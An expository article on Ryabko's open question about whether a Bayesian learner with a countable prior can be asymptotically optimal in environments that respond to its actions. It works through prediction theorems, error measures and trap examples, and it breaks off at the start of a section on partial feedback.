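# Bayesian agents in environments that respond to their actions, and whether a countable prior can be optimal

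## The question and the terms it uses

Bayesian learning is a general method for dealing with an unknown process. A learner starts with several weighted hypotheses about how the process works, and as data arrive, it shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted the data well. The method has a strong theory for learners that only observe and forecast. A gambler choosing between slot machines has a harder problem, because what the gambler observes depends on which machine they choose.

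Suppose some learner does as well in the long run as any learner could, whichever environment in a given set it faces. Is there then a Bayesian learner that does equally well throughout the set with only countably many hypotheses, meaning hypotheses that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on?

Daniil Ryabko, a mathematician then at the French research institute INRIA, raised the question at the end of *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes* (2009), published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2010. The paper is about forecasting, and its main theorem is that if any predictor works for every process in a class, then a Bayesian mixture of countably many members of the class works too. The closing paragraph turns to the wider problem of finding the best response to an environment that itself responds to the learner, which Ryabko thought was clearly much more difficult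 but also far richer in applications. He asked how to build a learner that is asymptotically optimal in every environment of a given set, and said it would be interesting to know whether the existence of such a learner guarantees "a Bayesian learner with a countably supported prior" that is just as good. He offered no conjecture either way.

The question suited a paper on forecasting. Ryabko argued in his introduction that to act well in unknown surroundings, an agent must at least predict how they will behave. But an agent that explores keeps changing its actions, so the responses it gets do not follow a fixed statistical pattern, and forecasting methods that assume one do not readily apply.

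### Actions, observations and rewards

A gambler faces two slot machines, A and B. Each pays either one coin or nothing, with fixed odds that the gambler does not know. On every turn the gambler pulls one lever and sees whether a coin drops.

The general setting has the same shape. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, describe a loop in which the learner takes an action a, and the environment returns an observation o and a numerical reward r. The record of all past turns is the history, h. A policy is the learner's rule for choosing the next action from the history, possibly at random, and π(a | h) stands for the probability that it picks a. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward, given the history and the current action: μ(o, r | h, a). Multiplying these terms turn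 by turn gives the probability of any history:

P(a₁ o₁ r₁ … aₜ oₜ rₜ) = π(a₁) · μ(o₁, r₁ | a₁) · … · π(aₜ | h) · μ(oₜ, rₜ | h, aₜ)

where h in the last two terms is the history before turn t. If machine A pays 70% of the time and B pays 40%, the chance that the gambler first pulls A and wins, then pulls B and loses, is π(A) · 0.7 · π(B | A, win) · 0.6.

Ryabko and Hutter take the sets of actions, observations and rewards to be finite, but they allow an environment to depend on everything that has happened so far. For example, an environment could be a gambling machine with two levers, one of which pays out only after the gambler has pulled the other a hundred times in a row.

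An environment is passive if the learner's actions do not affect the observations and the learner knows in advance the scoring rule that determines each reward from the current action and observation. Every other environment is reactive. Forecasting the next symbol of a sequence is the standard passive task. The forecast affects the forecaster's score but not the next symbol. Ryabko (2011), in *Learnability in Problems of Sequential Inference*, treats sequence prediction as the special case in which actions do not affect the environment.

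Whether the slot machines form a reactive environment depends on what the gambler sees. If the casino runs both machines on every turn and posts both results on a screen, the gambler's choice affects their winnings but not their information, so the learning problem is purely one of forecasting. Without the screen, the environment is reactive, because pulling A's lever doesn't show the gambler what B would have paid.

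### Classes, priors and mixtures

The learner does not know the true environment, but it knows a class C of environments that contains it. For the gambler, C might be the set of all pairs of odds for A and B. Some restriction on C is unavoidable, and Ryabko and Hutter give a short argument for this in the passive case. For any deterministic rule for guessing the next symbol, there is a sequence that contradicts every guess, so if C contains all sequences, every such rule fails completely on at least one of them.

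A prior assigns the environments in C their starting weights. When the prior covers a finite or countably infinite list, each environment on the list gets a positive weight and the weights add up to 1. The weighted sum of the environments is called the mixture, and theorists usually write it ξ. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, give the standard formulas in current notation. The mixture's forecast is

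ξ(o, r | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) · ν(o, r | h, a)

where the sum runs over the environments ν on the list and w(ν | h) is the weight of ν after history h. Once the learner has taken action a and received o and r, Bayes' rule changes each weight to

w(ν | h, a, o, r) = w(ν | h) · ν(o, r | h, a) / ξ(o, r | h, a)

So an environment gains weight exactly when it gave the actual outcome a higher probability than the mixture did.

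In an invented example with two environments, machine A pays a coin with probability 3/4 in the first and 1/4 in the second, while machine B pays with probability 1/2 in both. The gambler starts with weight 1/2 on each environment. The mixture's probability that the first pull on A pays is 1/2 · 3/4 + 1/2 · 1/4 = 1/2. If it pays, the weight of the first environment rises to (1/2 · 3/4) / (1/2) = 3/4. If the next pull on A pays nothing, that weight falls back to (3/4 · 1/4) / (3/8) = 1/2.

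If the gambler pulls B instead, the weights don't change, because the two environments agree about B and the fraction in Bayes' rule equals 1. A gambler who never pulls A will still have weights of one half each after a million turns. This can't happen to the gambler with the screen, who gets the evidence about A regardless.

The meaning of "Bayesian learner" also depends on whether the task is forecasting or acting. In a forecasting task, the mixture is a complete learner because its probabilities are the forecasts. In a reactive environment, the mixture supplies only a forecast for each possible action, so the learner also needs a policy for choosing one. The usual choice is the Bayes-optimal policy, which maximises expected reward under the mixture. Marcus Hutter, Ryabko's co-author in 2008, built his theory of ideal agents on this policy, and Ryabko's closing paragraph cites Hutter's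 2005 book on the subject. But other policies also use a prior and Bayes' rule, and the wording of the question does not exclude them.

### Countable lists and uncountable classes

A coin's bias is its probability of landing heads. Rational biases, which are fractions of whole numbers, can be listed by increasing denominator: 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4 and so on. The list includes every rational bias, so the class of coins with rational bias is countable. The class of coins with any bias between 0 and 1 is uncountable, because every list of such biases leaves some out. For example, it leaves out a decimal that differs from the first entry in its first digit, from the second entry in its second digit, and so on. The decimal uses no 0s or 9s, so it can't be on the list in a different decimal form. Similarly, pairs of rational odds for the slot machines are countable, but pairs of arbitrary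 odds are not.

This matters for priors because the weights must add up to 1. At most two environments can have a weight of 1/2 or more, and in general at most n can have 1/n or more, so only countably many can have positive weight. A prior on the rational coins can give every coin a positive weight, for instance 1/2 to the first on the list, 1/4 to the second, 1/8 to the third and so on, but a prior on all coins must give weight zero to all but countably many of them.

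One can spread a prior smoothly over the whole range, as statisticians routinely do with the bias of a coin. Ryabko gives two connected reasons for using a countable list instead. A smooth prior needs C to have the structure of a probability space, so that phrases like "the probability that the true process lies in this part of C" make sense. For coins, the bias supplies that structure, but a class of processes with no natural parameters has no obvious candidate, and one could impose the structure in many different ways. A countable prior is just a list of processes with weights, so it doesn't need this structure and C can be any set.

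The other reason is that a smooth prior on such an unstructured class typically gives a weaker guarantee. Results hold "with prior probability 1", meaning for all processes except a set to which the prior assigns probability zero. If the gambler spreads a prior evenly over all pairs of odds, the pairs in which machine A pays exactly half the time have total probability zero, so the guarantee could fail for all of them. Ryabko cites 1986 work by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showing that some well-defined Bayesian predictors fail on large parts of the class they are meant to cover. His own theorem on forecasting holds for every process in C, including those to which the countable prior gives no weight.

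"Countable" can describe either the class C or the prior, and the two uses are easy to confuse. If C is countable, a prior can give weight to every environment in it, so requiring a countable prior is no restriction. Ryabko's question is then whether Bayesian learners are good enough. If C is uncountable, a countable prior must give no weight to almost all of C, and the learner must still succeed in those environments. The importance of the uncountable case is partly a matter of taste. Ryabko and Hutter point out that the set of all computable probability measures is countable and large enough for most computational purposes. They also concede that a restriction to countable classes excludes the continuously parametrised families of ordinary statistics, such as tosses of a coin with unknown bias.

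### Doing as well as possible in the long run

In his closing paragraph, Ryabko asks for a learner that is "(asymptotically) optimal" but does not define the term. The reading closest to his earlier work with Hutter uses the long-run average reward, which is the limit of the average reward over the first m turns as m grows. With odds of 70% and 40%, a gambler who knew the odds would always pull A and get the best long-run average, 0.7 coins per turn.

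A policy is self-optimizing for a class if, in every environment of the class, it reaches the same long-run average reward as a policy that knew the environment from the start. Hutter (2002), in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, uses the term in this sense and notes that not every class has such a policy. Ryabko's question is therefore conditional on one existing. Losses that become negligible when averaged over time do not count, so the gambler can waste a thousand pulls at the start and still meet the standard.

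For the two slot machines, there is a policy that is self-optimizing whatever the odds. Suppose the gambler alternates between A and B on turns 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and on every other turn pulls the machine with the better record so far. Both machines get infinitely many pulls, so by the law of large numbers their records converge to the true odds, and from some point on the gambler picks a best machine on every turn not reserved for experiments. The experiments take up only about √m of the first m turns, a share that tends to zero. This policy uses no prior, but it shows that the uncountable class of all pairs of odds meets the condition in Ryabko's question. The question is then whether a Bayesian learner with a countable prior, such as one on the rational odds, can match it.

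### Ryabko's later view

In 2008 Ryabko and Hutter proved that a self-optimizing policy exists for any countable class of environments that let a learner recover quickly enough from its mistakes. They called lifting the countability requirement "perhaps the main open problem". Ryabko's 2010 question suggests one way to approach that problem. If the answer were yes, anyone looking for a learner for an uncountable class could search only among countable mixtures, as the prediction theorem already allows for forecasting. In 2011 Ryabko was still drawing on the prediction results in his work on reactive environments, and wrote that in view of them countable classes were "a natural first step" towards the general problem.

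Later papers strengthened the prediction results. Ryabko's *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (2016) showed that for any class, including those on which no predictor's error vanishes, considering only Bayesian predictors with countable priors loses nothing in asymptotic average error. His *Finite-time optimality of Bayesian predictors* (2018) extended this to finite times, with an extra cumulative error that grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of observations.

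In his book *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020), Ryabko still sees no reason to suppose that the prediction results generalise directly to environments that respond. He names two separate difficulties, traps (mistakes that no later action can undo) and the need to explore. If a class has traps that no single policy can avoid in all its environments, then no learner is optimal throughout the class, and the condition in the 2010 question is not met. The need to explore is a greater threat to a positive answer because it can cause trouble even when that condition is met. With the slot machines, for example, a Bayesian learner might stop experimenting while the gambler with the reserved turns continues.

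## Passive prediction: how a countable prior covers an uncountable class

In passive prediction, an unknown process μ from a known class C produces a sequence of symbols x₁, x₂, x₃, … from a finite alphabet. Before each symbol appears, a predictor assigns a probability to every value it could take. Multiplying these step-by-step probabilities gives a probability for every finite sequence, so a predictor is the same kind of mathematical object as a process. Members of C and mixtures of them can therefore serve as predictors.

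Laplace's rule is the classic predictor for a coin of unknown bias. After k heads in n tosses, it gives heads a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) on the next toss, and these forecasts converge to the true bias whatever it is. The rule is a Bayesian mixture with a uniform prior over all biases from 0 to 1. Ryabko's theorem implies that a prior over a countable list of biases can replace this uniform prior, and that the average error will still tend to zero.

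### Two measures of error

Total variation compares two predictions of the whole future. Let A be any future event, such as "the next symbol is 0" or "the share of 0s tends to one third". The total variation distance after n symbols is the largest gap between the probabilities that μ and a predictor ρ give to any such event:

sup_A | μ(A | x₁…xₙ) − ρ(A | x₁…xₙ) |

The predictor ρ predicts μ in total variation if this distance tends to zero with probability 1 when μ generates the data.

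The other measure, expected average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is much more lenient. It concerns only the next symbol, and it averages over time. For a single forecast, the KL divergence is

Σ μ(a | x₁…xₜ) · log₂ [ μ(a | x₁…xₜ) / ρ(a | x₁…xₜ) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next symbols a. It is zero if the forecast is exactly right and infinite if ρ rules out a symbol that can occur. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time and the forecast is 50%, the divergence is 0.7 · log₂(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 · log₂(0.3/0.5), or about 0.12 bits. Adding up the divergences over the first n steps, and taking the expected value over the sequences that μ might produce, gives the cumulative error Dₙ(μ, ρ). The predictor succeeds on μ if Dₙ(μ, ρ)/n tends to zero. It may go on making bad forecasts forever, as long as they become rare enough.

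Logarithms turn products into sums, so the cumulative error has a simpler form:

Dₙ(μ, ρ) = expected value of log₂ [ μ(x₁…xₙ) / ρ(x₁…xₙ) ]

Forecasting well on average therefore means giving the sequence that actually occurs a probability not too far below the one μ gives it. Even if ρ's probability is a thousand times lower, the cumulative error is only about 10 bits, which is negligible over a million symbols.

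### The theorem, and what a mixture inherits from its members

Suppose that some predictor ρ, of any kind, predicts every μ in C in total variation. Ryabko proved that C then has members μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on whose mixture

ξ = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + w₃μ₃ + …

also predicts every μ in C in total variation, for any positive weights that add up to 1. The same holds for expected average KL divergence, except that the weights need some care. The theorem assumes nothing about C beyond the existence of ρ. An earlier version of both results is in Ryabko (2009), in *Characterizing predictable classes of processes*.

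For KL divergence, much of the work comes from one inequality. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so the mixture gives every sequence at least wₖ times the probability that μₖ gives it. Taking logarithms,

Dₙ(μ, ξ) ≤ Dₙ(μ, μₖ) + log₂(1/wₖ)

The mixture's cumulative error exceeds that of its k-th member by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the sequence runs and whichever process μ generates it, inside C or not. If μ is on the list with a weight of 1/1000, the mixture's total error over all time is at most 10 bits. A countable class can be listed in full, so the mixture's total error is finite for every process in it.

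Coins show how the inequality reaches beyond the list. Let ξ be a mixture of all coins with rational bias, and suppose the true probability of heads is p = 1/π, about 0.318. This number is irrational, so the true coin is not on the list, but a coin with bias q = 1/3 is. Applied to that coin, the inequality gives

Dₙ/n ≤ (−log₂ w_q)/n + h(p, q)

where h(p, q) = p · log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) · log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)) is the error per toss of forecasting q when the truth is p. If the coin with bias 1/3 has weight 1/1000, then after 10,000 tosses the first term is about 0.0010 and the second about 0.0007, so the average error is at most about 0.0017 bits per toss.

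More tosses shrink the first term but leave the second at 0.0007. The list also contains closer coins, and the inequality holds for all of them at once. The fraction 7/22 is so close to 1/π that its error per toss is less than a ten-millionth of a bit. If its weight is one in a million, its first term is 20 bits, rather than 10, divided by the number of tosses, so its bound is worse at first but better after about 13,500 tosses. After a million tosses, its bound is 0.00002 bits per toss, compared with 0.00075 for the earlier coin. Rational biases come arbitrarily close to every p, so the mixture's average error tends to zero for every p and any positive weights.

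### Why no predictor handles all coins in total variation

Prediction in total variation is equivalent to absolute continuity. A process μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ρ if ρ gives positive probability to every event to which μ does. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that ρ then predicts μ in total variation, and Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved the converse in 1994.

No predictor, including Laplace's, can meet this condition for the class of all coins. Let T_p be the event that the share of heads tends to exactly p. A coin with bias p gives this event probability 1, and every other coin gives it probability 0. To meet the condition, a predictor would have to give T_p a positive probability for every p between 0 and 1. But these events are mutually exclusive, so only countably many of them can have a positive probability, for the same reason that a prior can give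 positive weight to only countably many processes.

The mixture of rational coins assigns probability 1 to the share of heads tending to a rational number, and no finite run of tosses changes that. The coin with bias 1/π assigns this event probability 0, so the total variation distance between the two stays at 1, its maximum, even as the mixture's forecasts for the next toss become almost perfect. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* contains the general result that, for any process and any predictor, this distance tends to either 0 or 1.

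Some uncountable classes satisfy the condition. Suppose a casino owns two known coins, picks one at random with unknown odds, and tosses it forever. Each value of the odds gives a different process, so the class is uncountable, but an equal mixture of the two coins predicts every process in the class in total variation.

### The greedy cover

The total variation proof is a good model for the harder KL proof. Let ρ be the predictor that works for all of C. By Kalai and Lehrer's result, every μ in C is absolutely continuous with respect to ρ. For each μ, let T(μ) be the set of infinite sequences along which the ratio of ρ's probability to μ's converges to a finite, positive number. The data fall in T(μ) with probability 1 under μ and with positive, though possibly small, probability under ρ.

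Ryabko then picks members of C one at a time. The first is a member whose set has nearly the largest probability under ρ, and each later pick is one whose set adds nearly the most probability to what the earlier picks cover. A best choice may not exist, so the first pick only has to come within 1/2 of the best possible, the second within 1/4, the third within 1/8, and so on. The newly covered pieces don't overlap, so their probabilities under ρ add up to at most 1 and must shrink to zero.

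The countable list therefore covers T(μ) for every μ in C, except for a part with probability zero under μ. Suppose instead that, for some μ in C, the list left uncovered a part of T(μ) with positive probability under μ. By absolute continuity, that part would also have positive probability δ under ρ. Every pick could then have added at least δ, so the added pieces could not have shrunk to zero.

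The last step is to check that every μ in C is absolutely continuous with respect to the mixture ξ of the chosen members. If μ gives an event positive probability, it also gives positive probability to the part of the event that the chosen sets cover, and so does ρ. At least one of those sets therefore overlaps the event with positive probability under ρ. The member corresponding to that set gives the overlap positive probability, and so does ξ. Blackwell and Dubins's result then shows that ξ predicts μ. This argument works for any choice of positive weights.

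### The proof for KL divergence

For coins and most other classes of interest, the true process is not absolutely continuous with respect to any predictor that works for the whole class. The ratio ρ(x₁…xₙ)/μ(x₁…xₙ) falls to zero as n grows, so the sets T(μ) can no longer be used. But if ρ's average error vanishes, the ratio usually falls more slowly than any exponential. Ryabko uses this slower decay to build a separate cover for each length n.

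**Sets where μ(x) is not much smaller than ρ(x).** For each μ in C, let Tₙ(μ) be the set of sequences x of length n for which μ(x) ≥ ρ(x)/n. Every sequence outside this set has μ(x) < ρ(x)/n, and the values of ρ(x) add up to at most 1, so the total probability of these sequences under μ is at most 1/n. For large n, data drawn from μ therefore almost certainly fall inside the set.

For each n, Ryabko greedily picks the member whose set has the largest probability under ρ, then the member whose set adds the most, and continues until no set adds anything. There are finitely many sequences of length n, so the list of picks for each n is finite, and the lists for all n together contain countably many members. The added pieces don't overlap, so their probabilities sum to at most 1. These probabilities never increase from one pick to the next, so the k-th is at most 1/k. After k picks, the uncovered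 part of any member's set also has probability at most 1/k under ρ, because no set could have added more than the k-th pick did.

**Slowly falling weights.** Within the list for length n, the k-th pick gets a weight proportional to 1/k², and the list as a whole gets a weight proportional to 1/n². Half of the total weight goes to a safety component, a further countable mixture of members of C, which limits the mixture's loss on any sequence to roughly that of uniform guessing. If x lies in the set of one of the first k picks, then

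ξ(x) ≥ constant · (1/n²) · (1/k²) · ρ(x)/n

so on these sequences the mixture's log loss exceeds ρ's by at most about 2 log₂ k + 3 log₂ n bits.

**How many picks are enough.** Suppose that after k picks the uncovered part of Tₙ(μ) still has probability u under μ. Its probability under ρ is at most 1/k. A predictor that gives a probability of 1/k or less to something that happens with probability u has a large error, and Ryabko's calculation turns this into a bound:

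u ≤ ( Dₙ(μ, ρ) + log₂ n + constant ) / log₂ k

Because ρ predicts μ, the numerator is small compared with n, so log₂ k can grow faster than the numerator but more slowly than n. Then u tends to zero, and so do the 2 log₂ k bits when divided by n.

Suppose the alphabet has two symbols and ρ's cumulative error grows like √n. Let log₂ k be n to the power 3/4. At n = 100 million, the numerator is about 10,000 and log₂ k is one million, so the uncovered part has a probability of about 1% at most. The weights add about two million bits to the total loss, or 0.02 bits per symbol. On the uncovered 1%, the safety component keeps the loss to about one bit per symbol, which adds roughly another 0.01 to the average. The probability bound and both per-symbol figures go to zero slowly as n grows. The number k is used only in the analysis. The mixture is the same for every μ in C, and defining it doesn't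 require knowing how fast ρ's error grows.

The construction shows what form a solution can take, but it is not a practical way to find one. It starts from a predictor ρ that already works, and at each step it searches an arbitrary class for the member that adds the most. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* states that finding such a predictor for a given class is still an unsolved problem in general.

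### Why a shrinking probability costs nothing on average

The last step of the proof applies a simple rule. If a predictor gives every sequence of length n at least cₙ times the probability that μ gives it, then its average error on μ is at most log₂(1/cₙ)/n. This error vanishes even if cₙ goes to zero, as long as cₙ falls more slowly than every exponential. For Laplace's rule and any coin, cₙ = 1/(n + 1), so the average error after 10,000 tosses is at most about 0.0013 bits. A predictor that forecasts 1/2 for every binary symbol learns nothing, but it satisfies the condition for every binary process with cₙ = 2⁻ⁿ, which only guarantees an average error of at most 1 bit.

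In an example from Ryabko, whether a mixture over a list of processes predicts well depends on the weights. The k-th process on the list produces k zeros and then only ones. The true process, which is not on the list, produces only zeros. After n zeros, the only listed processes consistent with the data are those with k ≥ n, and the probability the mixture assigns to the data is their combined weight.

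- With weights proportional to 1/k², the combined weight is about 0.6/n. After 1,000 zeros the cumulative error is about 11 bits, or 0.011 per symbol, and the average tends to zero.
- With weights 2⁻ᵏ, the combined weight is 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾. After 1,000 zeros the cumulative error is 999 bits, and the average tends to one bit per symbol.

With weights 2⁻ᵏ, the processes that predict a one on the next step always hold exactly half of the remaining weight, so the mixture still gives another zero probability 1/2 after a million zeros. With weights proportional to 1/k², the probability it gives another zero after n zeros is close to n/(n + 1). Both mixtures fail in total variation because they give "zeros forever" a probability of zero.

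The guarantee depends as much on averaging the error over time as on the slow decline of cₙ. Suppose the true process produces only ones, and a predictor forecasts a one with certainty except at rare steps, where it gives a one a probability of 1/2. If those steps are sparse enough, cₙ falls as slowly as desired and the average error vanishes, but the forecasts at those steps remain wrong by 1/2 forever. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* uses this example to show that no rate of decline towards zero is slow enough to guarantee good forecasts at every step.

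The same book shows how much the argument depends on the logarithm. Suppose we measure error by the average absolute difference between the forecast and the true probability. Let the truth be a fair coin, and let ρ forecast 1/2 on every toss except a very rare few, on which it gives heads a probability of zero. By this measure ρ is a good predictor, since its mistakes are rare. Now mix ρ in equal parts with a predictor that always gives heads a probability of 1/3. The first time heads comes up on one of the rare tosses, Bayes' rule cuts ρ's weight to zero, and the mixture forecasts 1/3 on every later toss, so it predicts badly even though ρ predicts well. Under KL divergence, an inequality prevents mixing from ruining a good predictor in this way. The example does not contradict it, because ρ's KL error is already infinite. Ryabko's proof needs some inequality of this kind, and long-run reward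 does not satisfy one.

### Predictable without being separable

One might conclude from the coin example that a countable prior works because its members come close to every process in the class. A class is called separable, under a given measure of distance, if it has a countable subset with members arbitrarily close to every process in the class.

The suggestion is right for total variation. Ryabko proved that a predictor for C exists exactly when C is separable in total variation distance, and that any mixture over a countable dense subset of C, with positive weights, is then a predictor. Separability is enough because if a process μ in C gives an event probability ε > 0, some process in the subset is within ε/2 of μ and gives the event probability at least ε/2, so the mixture gives it positive probability. μ is therefore absolutely continuous with respect to the mixture, which implies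 that the mixture predicts μ.

For KL divergence, separability is sufficient but not necessary. The coin argument works for any class in which a countable subset comes close to every member in long-run average KL divergence. It also works for the class of all stationary processes, whose statistics do not change over time. Boris Ryabko built a predictor for that whole class in 1988. A countable mixture can also predict every stationary process if it includes, for every k, all processes with rational probabilities in which the next symbol depends only on the last k symbols.

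Ryabko's counterexample is the class of all deterministic binary sequences with fewer than √n zeros among the first n symbols, for every n. The class is uncountable because there are infinitely many positions where one can choose whether to put a zero. Any two different members have infinite KL divergence, because each assigns probability zero to the other's sequence from the point where they differ. Every member outside a countable subset is therefore infinitely far from every member in it.

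Even so, the class is easy to predict. Suppose the forecaster assigns probability 1/(k + 1) to a zero at step k. Over the first n symbols, each zero adds at most log₂(n + 1) bits of error, and there are fewer than √n zeros. All the ones together add at most another log₂(n + 1) bits. The average error is therefore below (√n + 1) · log₂(n + 1)/n, which is about 0.13 bits per symbol at n = 10,000 and 0.02 at n = one million.

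By the theorem, some countable mixture of these fixed sequences must also work, and here we can construct one explicitly. For each length n, we take every possible opening of that length and choose one member of the class that begins with it. There are finitely many openings of each length, so the full list of chosen sequences is countable. For any true sequence and any n, some sequence on the list agrees with the true one for the first n symbols. That sequence will usually differ from the true one later, but another on the list will match it for longer, so no single listed sequence needs to stay close to the true one forever.

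The mixture's extra loss depends on the number of openings, because those of length n share a weight proportional to 1/n². There are at most (n + 1)^√n of them, so dividing the weight equally adds at most √n · log₂(n + 1) bits, plus about 2 log₂ n for the weight of the length. This total divided by n tends to zero. Ryabko has a more general condition of the same type. Each sequence of length n has a highest probability that any member of C gives it. If the sum of these probabilities over all sequences of length n grows more slowly than every exponential, a predictor for C exists. For coins the sum is at most n + 1.

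That condition is not necessary either. The class of binary sequences that are all zeros from some point on is countable, and so is easy to predict, but its sequences begin with every one of the 2ⁿ possible strings of n bits. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* reports that no nontrivial condition is known to be both necessary and sufficient for prediction in KL divergence.

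### Matching any predictor, even when the error never vanishes

The 2010 theorem covers only classes for which some predictor's average error goes to zero, and many classes have no such predictor. Suppose a coin's bias jumps to an arbitrary new value at unpredictable times, on average at most once in a hundred tosses. Every forecaster must relearn the bias after each jump, so the lowest achievable average error is about 0.04 bits per toss.

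*Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* explains that the mixture's error can be twice the best possible if one applies the 2010 proof to such classes. That proof uses only the fact that each chosen process is roughly as good as ρ on its own set, while the newer proof also uses the fact that a chosen process can be much better than ρ on part of that set. The newer proof sorts sequences into narrow bands according to how much more likely they are under μ than under ρ. In a band where μ's probability is 2ᵇ times higher, the cover may need about 2ᵇ members, so a member's weight may be as low as about 2⁻ᵇ. But that member also gives the sequence about 2ᵇ times ρ's probability, which cancels the low weight.

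With careful bookkeeping, this gives a guarantee at every finite time. For any class C and any predictor ρ, there is a countable mixture ξ of members of C such that

Dₙ(μ, ξ) ≤ Dₙ(μ, ρ) + 8 log₂ n + smaller terms

for every μ in C and every n. The smaller terms grow like log log n. At n = one million, 8 log₂ n is about 160 bits, or 0.00016 bits per symbol.

The result holds even for the class of all fixed binary sequences in which the share of ones tends to 1/3. The best possible predictor for this class always assigns probability 1/3 to a one, and its average error is about 0.92 bits per symbol. Each member of the class predicts every symbol with certainty, so its error is infinite if it differs from the true sequence anywhere. Yet a countable mixture of these members also achieves an average error of about 0.92 bits.

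The extra term cannot shrink to a constant. The sequences that are all zeros from some point on again provide a counterexample. On these sequences, the predictor ρ that always forecasts 1/2 has a cumulative error of exactly n bits after n steps. Any Bayesian mixture must put nearly all of its weight on sequences whose last 1 comes early. For a late step n, the 2ⁿ sequences whose last 1 comes just after step n share the little weight that remains, so at least one of them gets at most an equal share. On that sequence, the mixture's cumulative error at step n exceeds n bits, and the excess grows without limit as n increases.

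This comparison is for the worst sequence at the worst moment. On any one sequence in the class, the mixture's total error stays below a fixed number of bits, while ρ's grows forever. The excess in the example can also grow arbitrarily slowly, so it can be far below 8 log₂ n. This gap matters for small classes such as coins, where the best achievable cumulative error is only about half of log₂ n, so an extra 8 log₂ n would be about 16 times the error the mixture is supposed to match.

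### When the truth lies outside the class

All of these theorems assume that the true process belongs to C. One can instead treat the members of C as experts and assume nothing about where the data come from. The aim is then to do nearly as well as the member of C that forecasts the data best. A predictor's regret is its cumulative error minus that of the best member, and a good predictor's regret, divided by n, tends to zero.

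For a countable C, a Bayesian mixture still succeeds, because the inequality for mixtures holds whatever process generates the data. *Things Bayes can't do* (Ryabko, 2016) constructs an uncountable C for which some predictor has vanishing average regret but no Bayesian mixture over C does, whatever the prior, smooth or countable.

The construction uses an alphabet of 0, 1 and 2. The class C contains one process for each binary sequence s in which the share of ones tends to 1/3 at a suitable rate. As long as the data match s, the process generates a 1 with probability 1/3 and a 0 with probability 2/3. After the first mismatch, it generates only 2s.

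Suppose the data are exactly the sequence s. The process built on s has a loss of about 0.92 bits per symbol, and so does a simple predictor outside C that always forecasts a one with probability 1/3. In a Bayesian mixture over C, every process that still agrees with the data gives them a probability of about 2 to the power −0.92n. For a typical sequence, those processes together hold at most about 2 to the power −0.92n of the prior, because the prior divides a total weight of 1 among about 2 to the power 0.92n typical openings of length n. Multiplying these two factors gives the mixture a loss of about 1.84 bits per symbol, twice that of the simple predictor. Guessing uniformly among the three symbols would give a loss of only 1.58 bits per symbol.

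The same class is easy to predict when it does contain the true process, because data from the process built on s will soon depart from s by chance, and every symbol after that is a 2. The mixture fails on data that no member of C would be likely to produce.

In a third case, between these two, the truth may be outside C, but at least one member of C predicts it with vanishing average error. The positive theorem then holds again, on one condition. If any single predictor succeeds on all such truths, so does a countable mixture of members of C. This condition can fail, even for the stationary processes. Every fixed sequence has a stationary process that predicts it with vanishing average error, so a single predictor would have to succeed on every sequence, which is impossible.

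Ryabko advises choosing a class large enough to contain the truth, even if the best achievable error is then above zero. He also assumes that the true environment is in C when he asks about reactive environments, so the failure of mixtures when the truth is outside the class does not answer his question.

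## What goes wrong when the environment responds to actions

In passive prediction, a bad forecast increases the loss only at that step, because it doesn't affect the symbols that follow. Reactive environments add three difficulties: an action can do permanent damage, the learner sees only the result of the action it took, and changing the policy changes the data. One can occur without the others. The slot machines, for example, give only partial feedback, but no pull affects later payouts.

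### Irreversible actions

The standard example of a trap is a choice between heaven and hell. Hutter (2000) constructs it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, using two environments and two actions, 0 and 1. In environment μ₀, a first action of 0 brings a reward of 1 on every step forever, and a first action of 1 brings no reward on any step. In environment μ₁, the rewards are swapped. Later actions make no difference in either environment.

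A policy that knows the environment gets an average reward of 1. A learner that doesn't know the environment has to take its first action before any evidence arrives, so a deterministic policy gets an average of 0 in one of the two environments. If the learner instead takes action 0 with probability q, its expected average reward is q in μ₀ and 1 − q in μ₁, so it still gets 1/2 or less in at least one of them. After one step the learner knows which environment it is in, but it can't use that knowledge to improve its average reward.

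No policy is self-optimizing for this class, although it has only two members, so the class does not meet the condition in Ryabko's question.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proved that every learner, randomised or not, can face a trap of this kind. For any action that the learner picks first with positive probability p, the environment can impose a loss of 1 on every later round if the learner began with that action, and no loss otherwise. The learner's expected loss over T rounds is then about pT, while always repeating a different action would incur no loss.

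Exploration can cause permanent loss. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) gives an example in which a learner can repeat either of two actions forever without loss, but the first switch between them causes a loss on every later step. Any sensible learner will eventually try both actions and so incur these losses.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) say that theorists deal with traps by assuming that the learner can recover from every error, that it knows enough in advance to avoid disasters, or that it can ask for help. They take the third approach, with a mentor who shows the learner what to do when asked. If lessons from one situation carry over to similar ones, and some standard learning assumptions hold, both the average shortfall relative to the mentor and the rate of questions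 tend to zero. Some such assumptions are necessary, because in general a learner with a mentor either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, as Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) showed in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*.

Ryabko's learner has no mentor, and its only prior knowledge is the class C. The remaining option is to restrict C to environments where the learner can recover from mistakes, as Ryabko and Hutter did in 2008.

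### Feedback only on the action taken

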